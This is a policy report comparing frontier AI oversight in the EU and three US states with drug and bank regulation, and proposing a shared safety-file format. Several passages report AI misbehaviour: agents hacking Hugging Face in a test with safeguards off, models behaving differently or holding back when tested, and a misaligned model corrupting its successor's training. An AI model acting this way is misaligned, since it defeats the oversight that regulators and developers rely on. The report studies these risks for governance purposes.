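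He also thinks the template could spread without a treaty, because other governments and companies would adopt it if reusing an EU file cost less than preparing a separate one. He concedes that this is less likely in countries with their own AI industries, which may pay more for a domestic system to build expertise. Adoption is least likely in the American states, whose own laws require much less detail.

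The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out a more general form, which has 29 criteria, far fewer than the banks' FIRE form, and lets countries adapt their answers to their own laws. Neither form specifies which events a developer must report, and Christoph notes that even the EU's criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified. Still, the EU form covers so much more than the short state reports that a developer could fill it out first and draw the state reports from it.

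In the same month the Commission proposed a single entry point, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under several EU laws. A company would report once, and the system would pass the report to each authority. The laws involved mostly concern data protection, cybersecurity and banks' computer systems, so the proposal would help an AI developer mainly when a model incident is also a data breach or a hack.

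Narayan's proposal to share state filings through an existing financial-regulatory platform also concerns how filings are delivered more than what they contain. He starts from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the public could not use, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity. Under his plan, a state that received a warning about such a model in a quarterly summary could share the warning securely with other states without a new law.

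The plan makes sense for New York, whose AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. It may suit California less well, because California's summaries go to an emergency agency with no obvious reason to use a financial platform. A secure channel would also not help California officials interpret a New York file, although they would soon learn where the two states' files differ if they exchanged them regularly.

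### When federal rules could replace state ones

As the first section explained, New York and Illinois can let a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's own. California's law has a similar clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The California and New York clauses cover only incident reports, while the Illinois clause also covers safety frameworks and outside audits. Morrison Foerster does not list model reports under any of the three.

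Each state decides separately whether to accept federal reports in place of its own, so one federal law could have different effects in different states. If Congress required incident reports within five days, California, which allows 15 days, could easily accept them. New York and Illinois, which allow only 72 hours, could refuse. The developer would then file a federal report and two state reports, one fewer than if no state had accepted the federal report.

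CSIS reports that the core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. Federal agencies might set rules before Congress does, because the clauses in the state laws that make room for federal rules also mention regulations and guidance. Morrison Foerster thinks these clauses also make courts less likely to find that a federal law overrides the state laws when Congress has not said so.

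In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The act Newsom signed in September accepts only federal rules in place of its own, and only for incident reports.

The request would have removed most of the duplication between the EU and California. It would also have deprived Californians of much of what their law gives them, because the state act requires publication and the Code mostly does not. Signing the Code is only a promise to follow it, and the AI Office could not yet enforce it at the time.

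### The case against a shared format

Evaluation methods change quickly, so a form that names particular tests would soon be out of date. In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues recommended FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as one of the tests that could still distinguish leading models. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to the technology site QbitAI. Drug regulators took more than two and a half years to put their common dossier into use after agreeing on it. An AI format introduced that slowly would describe an earlier generation of models.

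Christoph replies that a common format can let developers choose their own tests and standardize only how they describe them. That answers much of the objection, since every test has a model version, a set of testers and a time limit. But the G7 questionnaire shows the risk of leaving too much open. A developer could choose an easy test, and the summary would look much like that of a hard one. The format would therefore have to require developers to explain why their tests are hard enough. Delaney and colleagues similarly say a developer should explain any evidence it leaves out and present the best arguments against its own conclusions.

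Another objection is that the jurisdictions are still learning from the differences between their laws. If they had all needed to agree first, Illinois might have dropped its audit requirement, as New York and California dropped their third-party requirements. States already face pressure to conform. Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York's law because it "harmonizes directly" with California's, while the Center for Data Innovation considered even two such similar laws a step away from a national approach.

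This is a good argument against a common standard, and against equivalence clauses that let one federal rule replace three state rules, but it is much weaker against a common format. Illinois could keep its audit and still use the same headings as California. The experiment would be easier to judge, because researchers could compare audited companies' files with earlier files in the same layout. However, a common format creates some pressure to conform, because officials may stop asking for information that has no field in the form. A rule like FIRE's, which stops fully aligned authorities from adding items, would increase that pressure.

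Companies are likely to object to a common format most strongly on security grounds. EU model reports include test samples and future plans, and an internal-use report may describe which staff can access the model weights. If every authority held these files in the same layout, a single break-in could expose several companies, and the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can carry out such break-ins.

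But authorities can share a format without storing the files in one place. The FDA and its European counterpart use one dossier structure and keep separate copies, and the FSB collects no FIRE reports. The more realistic danger is that a developer with one complete file will send it to everyone, including state offices that asked only for a short summary. Four copies of the most sensitive version are harder to protect than one. Delaney and colleagues' annex suggests separating the sensitive parts so that each authority gets only what its law entitles it to see.

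### Who would maintain it

A reporting format needs an organization to answer questions about it, publish corrections and decide when to change it, as ICH does for the drug dossier. Five bodies could plausibly do this for AI.

| Candidate | What it brings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Runs the G7 questionnaire and wrote the 29-criteria incident framework | Its questionnaire collects only voluntary answers for publication |
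| EU AI Office | Receives the full EU filings and chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories | Other governments have no vote on its templates, and it has few staff |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Are writing technical standards for the AI Act | Their current work mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, not general-purpose models |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Brings together evaluation experts from ten members, including the EU, the UK, Japan and the US | Coordinates test methods but receives no filings |
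| Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers | Knows how companies test models and could draft quickly | Companies would write the form that regulators use to check them |

The Frontier Model Forum shares a weakness with ICH, where companies helped write the drug rules, but regulators at ICH could refuse to sign the final text. Delaney and colleagues would accept templates from either industry or regulators. A developers' association working alone, however, would have a strong incentive to leave out the fields that allow comparison, so regulators would need the final say.

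Only the AI Office can require developers to use a template, but American states would find its template the hardest to adopt because it would tie their forms to decisions made in Brussels. The International Network avoids this problem because the EU and the United States both belong to it. The UK, which coordinates the network in 2026, has promised to produce best-practice documents this year. These could become the basis for Christoph's evaluation summary, which the AI Office could then require. That depends on governments remaining interested, but CSIS finds that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of the technology.

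California, New York and Illinois have no seats of their own in the OECD or the network, where the federal government represents the United States. But the three states already require nearly the same few facts in incident reports, so their offices could agree on one form without waiting for either organization, and offer it to whichever body later takes on the wider format.

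## Where frontier AI differs from drugs and banks

A drug stays the same while officials read its dossier, its tests follow long-settled methods, and the company cannot sell it until a regulator agrees. Developers of frontier AI replace their models within months, test them by methods that are still changing, and can release them without asking anyone. Banks are a closer match in that their business also changes all the time, but bank supervisors have far more power over a bank than any authority has over an AI developer. Most of these differences affect how a shared AI file would have to work, and a few make parts of the older regimes impossible to copy.

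### New models every few weeks

The FDA takes up to two months to check a standard application for a new drug before accepting it, and aims to decide on it ten months after that. AI developers work on much shorter schedules. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a critic of government vetting who counted six models released within three months, or about one every two weeks. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026.

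The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. According to The Decoder, the top model on that index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, seven models could lead the index during the FDA's review of one drug.

Longer reviews also mean more models under review at once. If six new models arrive each quarter and officials take 30 days over each, they have about two under review at any time. With 90 days they have six, and with a year they have 24, most of them already out of date. A long review would also do less to keep a capability off the market than it does with drugs. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If an American developer waited a year for permission,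 a foreign developer outside the rules could publish something similar about eight months before that permission came.

So the drug timetable cannot work for AI, but a common format doesn't depend on it. The AI laws let a developer release a model as soon as the developer files, and a new version usually has much in common with the old one. The format would have to let a developer update a file within days and show what has changed since the last model.

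### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

Testers call such a set-up a harness. The two harnesses differed in what the model could keep between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that the model could build on earlier work. The table adds a third run from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

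| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in one harness with its reasoning turned off than in the other at full effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Both scores are accurate. The Standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so it is better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what a customer who sets the model up well would get. For safety, the higher score matters more, because officials want to know the most a model can do. Suppose a developer's framework promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a hacking test, and its new model was as sensitive to the harness as Astra was. The developer could test the model in the weaker harness,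 truthfully report 62.7%, and stay below its own threshold.

Readers can easily misread such figures. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web concedes that it printed the same comparison. In the same harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, but the mixed comparison made it look like thirteen. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled the model's scores. OpenAI had an interest in a higher number, but the later results for Astra suggest that it was right about the settings.

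Tests also stop being useful quickly. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath's hardest tier, and ExploitBench, scoring 100% on the last. Once a model gets everything right, officials can no longer use the test to judge whether the next model is more capable.

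In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure skill at AI research and programming. But they add that both tests may be close to saturation for the most capable models.

Measures used in medicine stay useful for longer than those used to evaluate frontier AI. Blood pressure is as informative today as it was when ICH began, and a randomised trial from 1995 still counts as evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) contrasted medicine's reliance on controlled trials with the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. They advised lawmakers to make it possible to change both the value of a legal threshold and the measure it uses.

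For now, this rules out a common standard that sets one score as dangerous for everyone. It makes a common format more useful, provided that developers have to describe the harness, because officials can learn little from a percentage alone. Authorities could also agree on which harness to use. The banks' trading results came closer together only after years of calculations on the same portfolios, and AI authorities may need similar rounds of testing on the same model. The international network of AI evaluation bodies would be well placed to organise them, since its members already work on test methods.

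### What exactly the file describes

A drug has the same composition wherever it is sold, and the company applies to sell it for a stated use. What an AI model can do depends on the instructions, tools and permissions that people give it. In the earlier Belgian example, the agent could destroy the pumps only because the plant had connected the model to its controls. In a chat window, the same model could at most have given bad advice about pumps.

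It is hard to say which product a frontier AI safety file describes. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that people all along the distribution chain can change a model's risks by training it further on their own data or building software around it. Regulators then have to decide which changes create a new product. Evidence is also harder to combine. Results from thousands of patients who took the same molecule can be pooled, but if ten companies run ten modified versions of a model and one causes harm, officials learn much less about the other nine.

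The same difficulty affects safety cases, the structured arguments engineers write to show that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants are safe enough for their purpose. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that traditional safety cases assume a system is built to a precise specification, gives the same output for the same input, and does not change after inspectors approve it. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Companies that build products on someone else's model also face the risk that the supplier may update it without warning. If the water plant had tested its agent in January and the developer had changed the model in February, the test results would have been for a system the plant no longer used.

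Filing by stated use fits frontier AI just as badly. The drug format normally calls for a separate efficacy summary for each disease, but nobody could list everything people do with a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that developers must look beyond intended uses to foreseeable misuse, and finds that most organisations do not work through such scenarios systematically.

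Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility that training may teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Drug trials can mislead too, for example when they enrol healthier patients than doctors later treat, but a tablet's chemistry does not depend on whether anyone is running a trial. With AI, even a carefully run test of behaviour may be a poor guide to how the model behaves after release. Tests of ability have the same weakness if the model can tell it is being tested and holds back.

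Drug and bank regulators already face versions of these problems. Doctors prescribe drugs for uses that no regulator reviewed, and companies change how they make a drug long after approval. A bank changes even more because it makes and sells loans every day, so a report on its balance sheet is out of date by the time the supervisor opens it. Supervisors therefore ask for the same tables every quarter. This makes bank reporting a better guide than the drug dossier for the parts of an AI file that concern a model in use, and the states' quarterly summaries of internal use already follow that pattern.

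### Use before release

The ban on selling unapproved drugs covers most of the danger they pose to the public. But AI developers use their models before selling them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models. Charnock and colleagues, who cite both cases, warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research or corrupt the training data of its successor.

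An unreleased model is also a more attractive target for theft than an unreleased drug. Carpenter and Ezell observe that failed drugs sit on the shelf and few people would want to seize them. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it immediately and choose which safeguards to keep.

A filing due only at release therefore comes too late for some of the risk. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report test scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also want to know how long the models work without human steering, and how much of what goes into training new models is reviewed by a human expert. Outsiders can also check internal systems, as when a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

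Drug law has a precedent for this outside the CTD. In the United States, a company needs FDA clearance to test a new drug on people, years before it applies to sell the drug. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar system in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually they might need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Internal use changes when the first filing is due and how often others follow, but a common format could cover it.

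### Who can stop a model

The regulators behind ICH could already keep a drug off the market, though in Europe that power lay at first with the member states' own agencies. A company that ignored their guidelines risked losing years of sales, so ICH could rely on recommendations. Under the four AI regimes, authorities mostly receive documents. The EU comes closest to the drug model, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, test a model and have it restricted or withdrawn. But these powers apply mainly after release, and a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch.

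The United States has no federal agency like the AI Office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, and Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether it has the staff to test several models at once. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on early access to models, then signed a revised version on 2 June. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final text allows 30.

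Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are advanced enough at hacking for the order to apply. Developers may then give the government access before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but a writer for Just Security argued that it still creates the benchmark a compulsory review would need. That may be true for the federal government, but officials in Brussels or Sacramento cannot use a classified result.

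The voluntary arrangement came under strain in June 2026, when the export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos. The company had no other way to enforce the ban on foreign nationals. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter safeguards. In July the libertarian Cato Institute complained that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or what had made them safe again, and called the result a licensing system in disguise. Cato opposes most regulation of this kind, but its point about missing reasons holds whatever one thinks of licensing, because other authorities cannot rely on a decision made without a written assessment.

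Weak institutions limit the comparison with ICH more than the pace of AI releases does. ICH brought together agencies with similar powers, whereas an AI version would pair the AI Office with three US state offices and a federal centre that can only make requests. These bodies can't rely on each other's assessments until more than one of them writes them. A common format doesn't need approval powers, but each authority must be able to require it under its own law. The states can already do so for incident reports, but no American authority can do so for the whole country.

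### A dozen filers

Drug regulators deal with hundreds of companies and European bank supervisors with thousands of institutions, but the drafters expected the EU's safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 developers. The closest precedent in size is the shared data on the largest banks, and only eight banks file the American report for that data.

Frontier AI has few filers, which makes it easier to agree on a common format but also reduces the savings from having one. If a common format spared each of ten developers 2,000 hours of work a year, roughly one full-time employee, the industry would save about ten salaries, a trivial amount for companies that each earn more than $500 million a year. The stronger reason for a common format is that officials could learn from comparing files.

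The small number of frontier AI developers also makes that learning harder. The study of FDA and European decisions covered 107 applications, and the European comparison of credit models covers 99 banks. With a dozen developers, one unusual company can change an average. Anonymous statistics may not stay anonymous, because readers can often guess which company had the incident.

The number of frontier AI developers may not stay small. Carpenter and Ezell think high costs could leave the field to a few dominant companies, which would make oversight easier. They also see reasons to expect the opposite, since better methods make training cheaper and smaller groups can adapt existing models. If the field does grow, a filing format designed for companies with compliance departments would need a shorter version.

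### Should AI models need approval, as drugs do?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed a month later fell far short of this, but the idea has serious defenders. If they succeed, a shared AI file would become much more like the CTD, because officials would have to make a decision on it.

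Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because of several conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | One molecule | Modified versions and added tools blur where one model ends and another begins |
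| Known companies | Patents and high costs make them visible | The main developers are known, but not everyone who adapts their models |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples | Some harms have never happened, so nobody can assign them a probability |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs before testing them on people | Most tests take place inside the company |
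| Visible development | Insurers and doctors rarely touch unapproved drugs | Large training runs show up in the use of computing power, but smaller or foreign ones may not |

Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are that officials would struggle to enforce tough testing rules and that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined harms on which drug approval depends. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

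Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they are not arguing against ever requiring approval. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter AI rules, such as reporting duties, to provide lessons in the same way. They are also wary of strong uniformity between jurisdictions because it would leave fewer approaches to learn from.

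The best argument against waiting for mature tests before introducing approval starts from Carpenter and Ezell's own account of the FDA. They write that a regulator's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. Companies ran better trials because a poor trial could keep a drug off the market. If that is right, approval helps tests to mature, and waiting for mature tests gets the order partly wrong. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that drug companies comply because they cannot sell without approval, while large technology companies can treat fines as a running cost. The penalties in the state laws support this point. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that its large-developer rules cover. Carpenter and Ezell also concede that the worst risks could materialise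 before the learning is done.

Others who favour approval accept much of this diagnosis. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites Carpenter and Ezell but still recommends approval, and lists several steps that governments should seriously consider first. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval would survive a challenge in US courts because its procedures protect developers even if the law treats a model's output as speech.

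The reply is more persuasive about incentives than about measurement. Today's tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that breaks into 50 of 50 test networks can hack, whatever harness the testers used. One that breaks into 5 may be harmless, or the testers may have used the wrong harness, as a comparison of Astra's two scores suggests. Drug approval requires the company to prove that its product is safe enough, and AI tests are worst at providing that kind of proof. Current methods could support giving officials the power to stop a model on strong evidence of danger, but officials could not know enough to certify a model as safe.

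Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects compulsory vetting to add little security and to harm innovation and competition. Opponents also object that approval would become political, and Cato fears that officials would punish companies they disliked. But Cato considers the informal American arrangement worse in some ways than formal licensing, under which an agency has to give technical reasons and a company can appeal.

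Congress has several competing proposals before it, though none is law. They differ in who would have to prove what.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The federal government | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft bill, November 2026 | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
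| Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, October 2026 | A federal authority, before release | The developer of a high-risk system has not shown that it is safe |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's bill would override some of them and, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026), would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic would be one of those developers, so its preference for a high bar is unsurprising. But requiring the government to prove danger suits the current state of testing better than requiring the company to prove safety. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes Jayapal's plan as modelled on the oversight of national banks, but the plan requires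 approval before release, which is closer to drug law.

The White House's answer is the accord that Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed in September. It relies mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form their AI legislation will take. Democratic leaders have not agreed on which committee should write it.

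## What a shared frontier AI file would contain

Under the current laws, officials mostly read a developer's evidence without having to decide whether to allow a release. A shared file would have to make that evidence easier to compare and question, and spare the developer from writing it up several times. The file described here is this report's own design, and no authority has proposed it. Most of its fields cover information the four regimes already ask for, and most of its structure has a precedent in drug or bank regulation.

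The file has seven parts. A developer would write the developer part once and keep it current, and complete the others for each model.

| Part | Contents | Who would use it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | Forms, contacts, registration, local questions | Each of the four authorities, in its own version | Module 1 of the drug dossier |
| Developer | Safety framework, governance, security | All four (Illinois from 2028) | The list of binding details in a drug's quality file |
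| Model and versions | What the model is and which versions exist | All four | Permanent identifiers in the electronic drug dossier |
| Risk claims | One argument for each risk | The EU in full, the states in summary | The clinical overview in the drug dossier |
| Evaluation records | One standard sheet for each test | The EU in full, the states in summary | Banks' public templates |
| Safeguards and monitoring | What limits each risk, and how well it works | All four | Banks' quarterly returns |
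| Confidential annex | Material that would help an attacker or a competitor | The EU, and state offices in part | The data hub for the largest banks |

### The company and the model

The regional part contains whatever differs between jurisdictions for legal reasons. The EU version contains the notice of the model. The New York and Illinois versions contain the registration with its list of owners, and from 2028 the Illinois version would also include the audit report. Every version names the legal event that made the filing due, such as the release of a substantially modified model. Cities are unlikely to add their own versions, because California's act overrides newer local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and METR notes that Illinois reserves the subject to the state.

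The developer part is the safety framework under fixed headings. Ten of the headings can come from the topics in New York's law, and the EU requires two more: how the developer decides that a risk is acceptable, and when it expects to reach its next risk tier. The governance section would name the people in four roles that the Code of Practice separates: overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring that work, and giving the board independent assurance about it. In the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors must not also run research or product development.

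Each statement in the framework would be marked as either a commitment or a description, an idea borrowed from the established conditions in the ICH guideline on drug changes. A developer that fears fines for breaking its own framework could then explain its methods at length while making only a few commitments.

The marks would not bind a state's Attorney General, because the laws penalise failure to follow the framework and draw no such distinction. The states would have to agree to respect the marks. California might be reluctant to ask for more detail, because its legislators dropped a draft that would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail".

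The part on the model and its versions has to settle what counts as one model. METR's example framework cites European Commission guidelines that treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that versions of a model can differ in their further training, tools or safeguards. The file would therefore need one permanent identifier for the training run and another for each version. An invented model called Alder might have three entries on the day of its release:

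- Alder-1, the public version, with all safeguards
- Alder-1-H, the same model without refusals, which testers use
- Alder-1-R, which the company's researchers use and which can edit the company's code

The two internal versions matter because Delaney and colleagues count a released model as being in internal use when staff have a version with more access or weaker filters. Each entry gives the computing power used in training, the tools, the safeguards, the standing instructions and who can use the version. For a public version, it also gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. In the United States, the short state report that smaller developers owe needs little beyond these five additional items, so a small developer could file little more than this part of the file.

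### Risk claims

The central part contains one entry for each risk, in the form that safety engineers use for a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe three elements: a claim that can be true or false, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The file would add the risk tier the model has reached and the conditions under which the claim would fail, both of which the EU already requires. For Alder's ability to help someone grow a dangerous virus, the entry might read:

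- **Claim:** Alder-1 is below the developer's third tier for biological risk, which starts at 75 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks completed with refusals switched off.
- **Argument:** It completed 60, and neither chance nor better prompting is likely to account for a gap of 15.
- **Evidence:** evaluation records 14 to 17.
- **Fails if:** a new prompting method raises the score by 10 or more, or the model gets a tool for ordering DNA.

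Officials can dispute a specific part of this argument. They might accept the score but doubt the threshold, or accept both but doubt the statement about prompting.

The entries would follow a fixed list of risks, each labeled with the laws that cover it. Harmful manipulation would be labeled only with EU law, and crimes that a model commits without supervision would be labeled only with state laws. A developer could leave the manipulation entry out of a state filing without changing the other entries.

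The file would also need a short list of permitted kinds of claim. Lee and colleagues warn that a "robustness claim" may mean different things to different teams. Three kinds would probably cover most cases: the model cannot do the harmful thing, it could but the safeguards prevent it, or it adds nothing to what people can already get. Officials should be wary of the last kind, because it relies on a comparison with systems that may never have had a safety assessment.

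### One evaluation record in full

The evaluation record matters most for comparison. The table gives all its fields, filled in for the virus test.

| Field | What the developer enters | Virus test on Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Identifier, and which safeguards were on | Alder-1-H, refusals off; repeated on Alder-1 with refusals on |
| Testers | Who ran the test, their independence and the time they had | Company staff and one outside laboratory; 25 working days |
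| Access | What testers could see or change | Answers and written reasoning; further training allowed; no direct access to weights |
| Tools and set-up | Software around the model, memory between steps, limits on time | Web search and sequence-design software; reasoning kept between steps; 4 hours per task |
| Effort to draw out ability | Methods tried, and the score before and after | 30 styles of prompt and extra training on laboratory protocols; 48 before, 60 after |
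| Sample | Number of tasks, how chosen, attempts at each | 100 drawn at random from 400; one attempt each |
| Scoring | Who scored, and how often they agreed | Two biologists who did not know whether a person or the model had answered; they agreed on 93 |
| Result and uncertainty | Score, 95% range, human comparison | 60 (50 to 69); trained biologists 45 (36 to 55); with refusals on, 4 (2 to 10) |
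| Known flaws | Anything that could make the score too high or too low | 7 tasks resemble published protocols; 3 runs crashed and counted as failures; in 2 the model remarked that it might be in a test |
| Expiry | When the test stops being enough to support a claim | 3 November 2027, or when any model scores 90 |

The 95% range accounts for chance in which tasks the testers drew. If they had used 20 tasks and the model had completed 12, the score would still be 60%, but the range would run from 39% to 78%, too wide to support a claim that the model's true score is below 75%. Running the same 20 tasks five times would produce 100 results but less information than 100 different tasks, so the record has separate fields for tasks and attempts. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show that a test is sound, but it sets no minimum.

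Chance often affects a score less than the test set-up does. The choice of harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while the range for Alder extends only about 9 points either way. The file therefore includes fields on set-up and effort. A rise from 48 to 60 after some extra work suggests that more work might raise the score again, which a reader who saw only the 60 could not know. Under the Code, testers should put in at least as much effort as the criminals they are worried about, and match the tools that customers are likely to give the model.

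Developers would have little reason to be frank about flaws. The Code partly addresses this by letting outside evaluators send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office. A shared record could also give evaluators their own column for flaws. A state's public report would need only the version, a summary of the test, the result and the role outsiders played, all of which the developer could take from the same record.

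### Safeguards, monitoring and the annex

Each safeguard would have an entry that lists the claims that depend on it, the versions that include it, the results of attempts to break it and its known limits. The EU already asks for these limits, and the Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

The second half of this part covers what the company observes once people are using the model, including its own staff. Some figures would be the same every quarter, as in a bank's returns:

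- how many copies of the model can change the company's code without a person's approval
- what share of their actions a monitor checks
- how many alerts a person has reviewed
- how many planted attacks the monitor caught

With a page of explanation, these would form the internal-use summary for the three states. The EU has no quarterly filing, but the developer could attach the latest figures to its next model report.

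The annex would hold four kinds of material: samples from dangerous tests, details of security and staff vetting, plans for future models, and text removed from public versions. Each would have its own list of recipients. The AI Office would get nearly all of it, whereas a state office would get only what belongs in its internal-use summary. Auditors in Illinois could read the original text, but METR reports that developers may limit copying and require auditors to work on the premises.

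State officials do not receive the text removed from public versions, so the file could include a checksum of that text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Officials who later obtained the text in a lawsuit could check that it was the version the developer had when it published the report.

### Three classes of change

A developer may change a model every week, and a full report on each change would overwhelm officials with paperwork. Drug regulators sort changes by risk, and the shared file would use the same approach, based on whether a change affects the risk claims.

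| Class | Test | What the developer does | Example for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Tools, safeguards and access are the same, and a short set of tests shows no rise beyond measurement error | Adds a line to the list of versions and sends it with the next filing | Faster software that gives the same answers |
| Notify | Something relevant changed, but every claim still holds with its safety margin | Sends the new line and the test results within five business days | Further training raises the virus score from 60 to 63 (range 53 to 72) |
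| New report | A claim fails or loses its margin, a listed condition occurs, or the model comes from a new pre-training run | Completes a full risk assessment and revises the file before users get the change | Further training raises the score to 72 (range 63 to 80) |

In these examples, the margin requires the top of the range to stay below 75. A score of 72 is under the threshold, but its range reaches 80, so the developer cannot be confident that the model is still in the lower tier. The developer could apply the higher tier's safeguards or test the model on about 900 tasks. If the score stayed at 72, the larger test would narrow the range to between 69 and just under 75. A real margin would have to be wider, to allow for prompting methods that nobody has tried yet.

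The developer would run the short tests at the points in METR's example framework, including after each stage of further training, before new teams get access, and before the model begins to run important internal operations. It would always compare the result with the last full report. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised the score too little to measure could add up to a large rise that the company only had to record.

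The rule fits the existing laws reasonably well. The test for the last class is close to the Code's trigger for updating a model report. In the United States, a company could write the rule into its framework as its definition of a substantial modification, and the states could then enforce it. The statutes are unlikely to provide more precise definitions. California's act doesn't even define the "material modification" of a framework, which starts a 30-day deadline (DLA Piper, 2025). No current law requires the notices in the middle class, so they would be voluntary.

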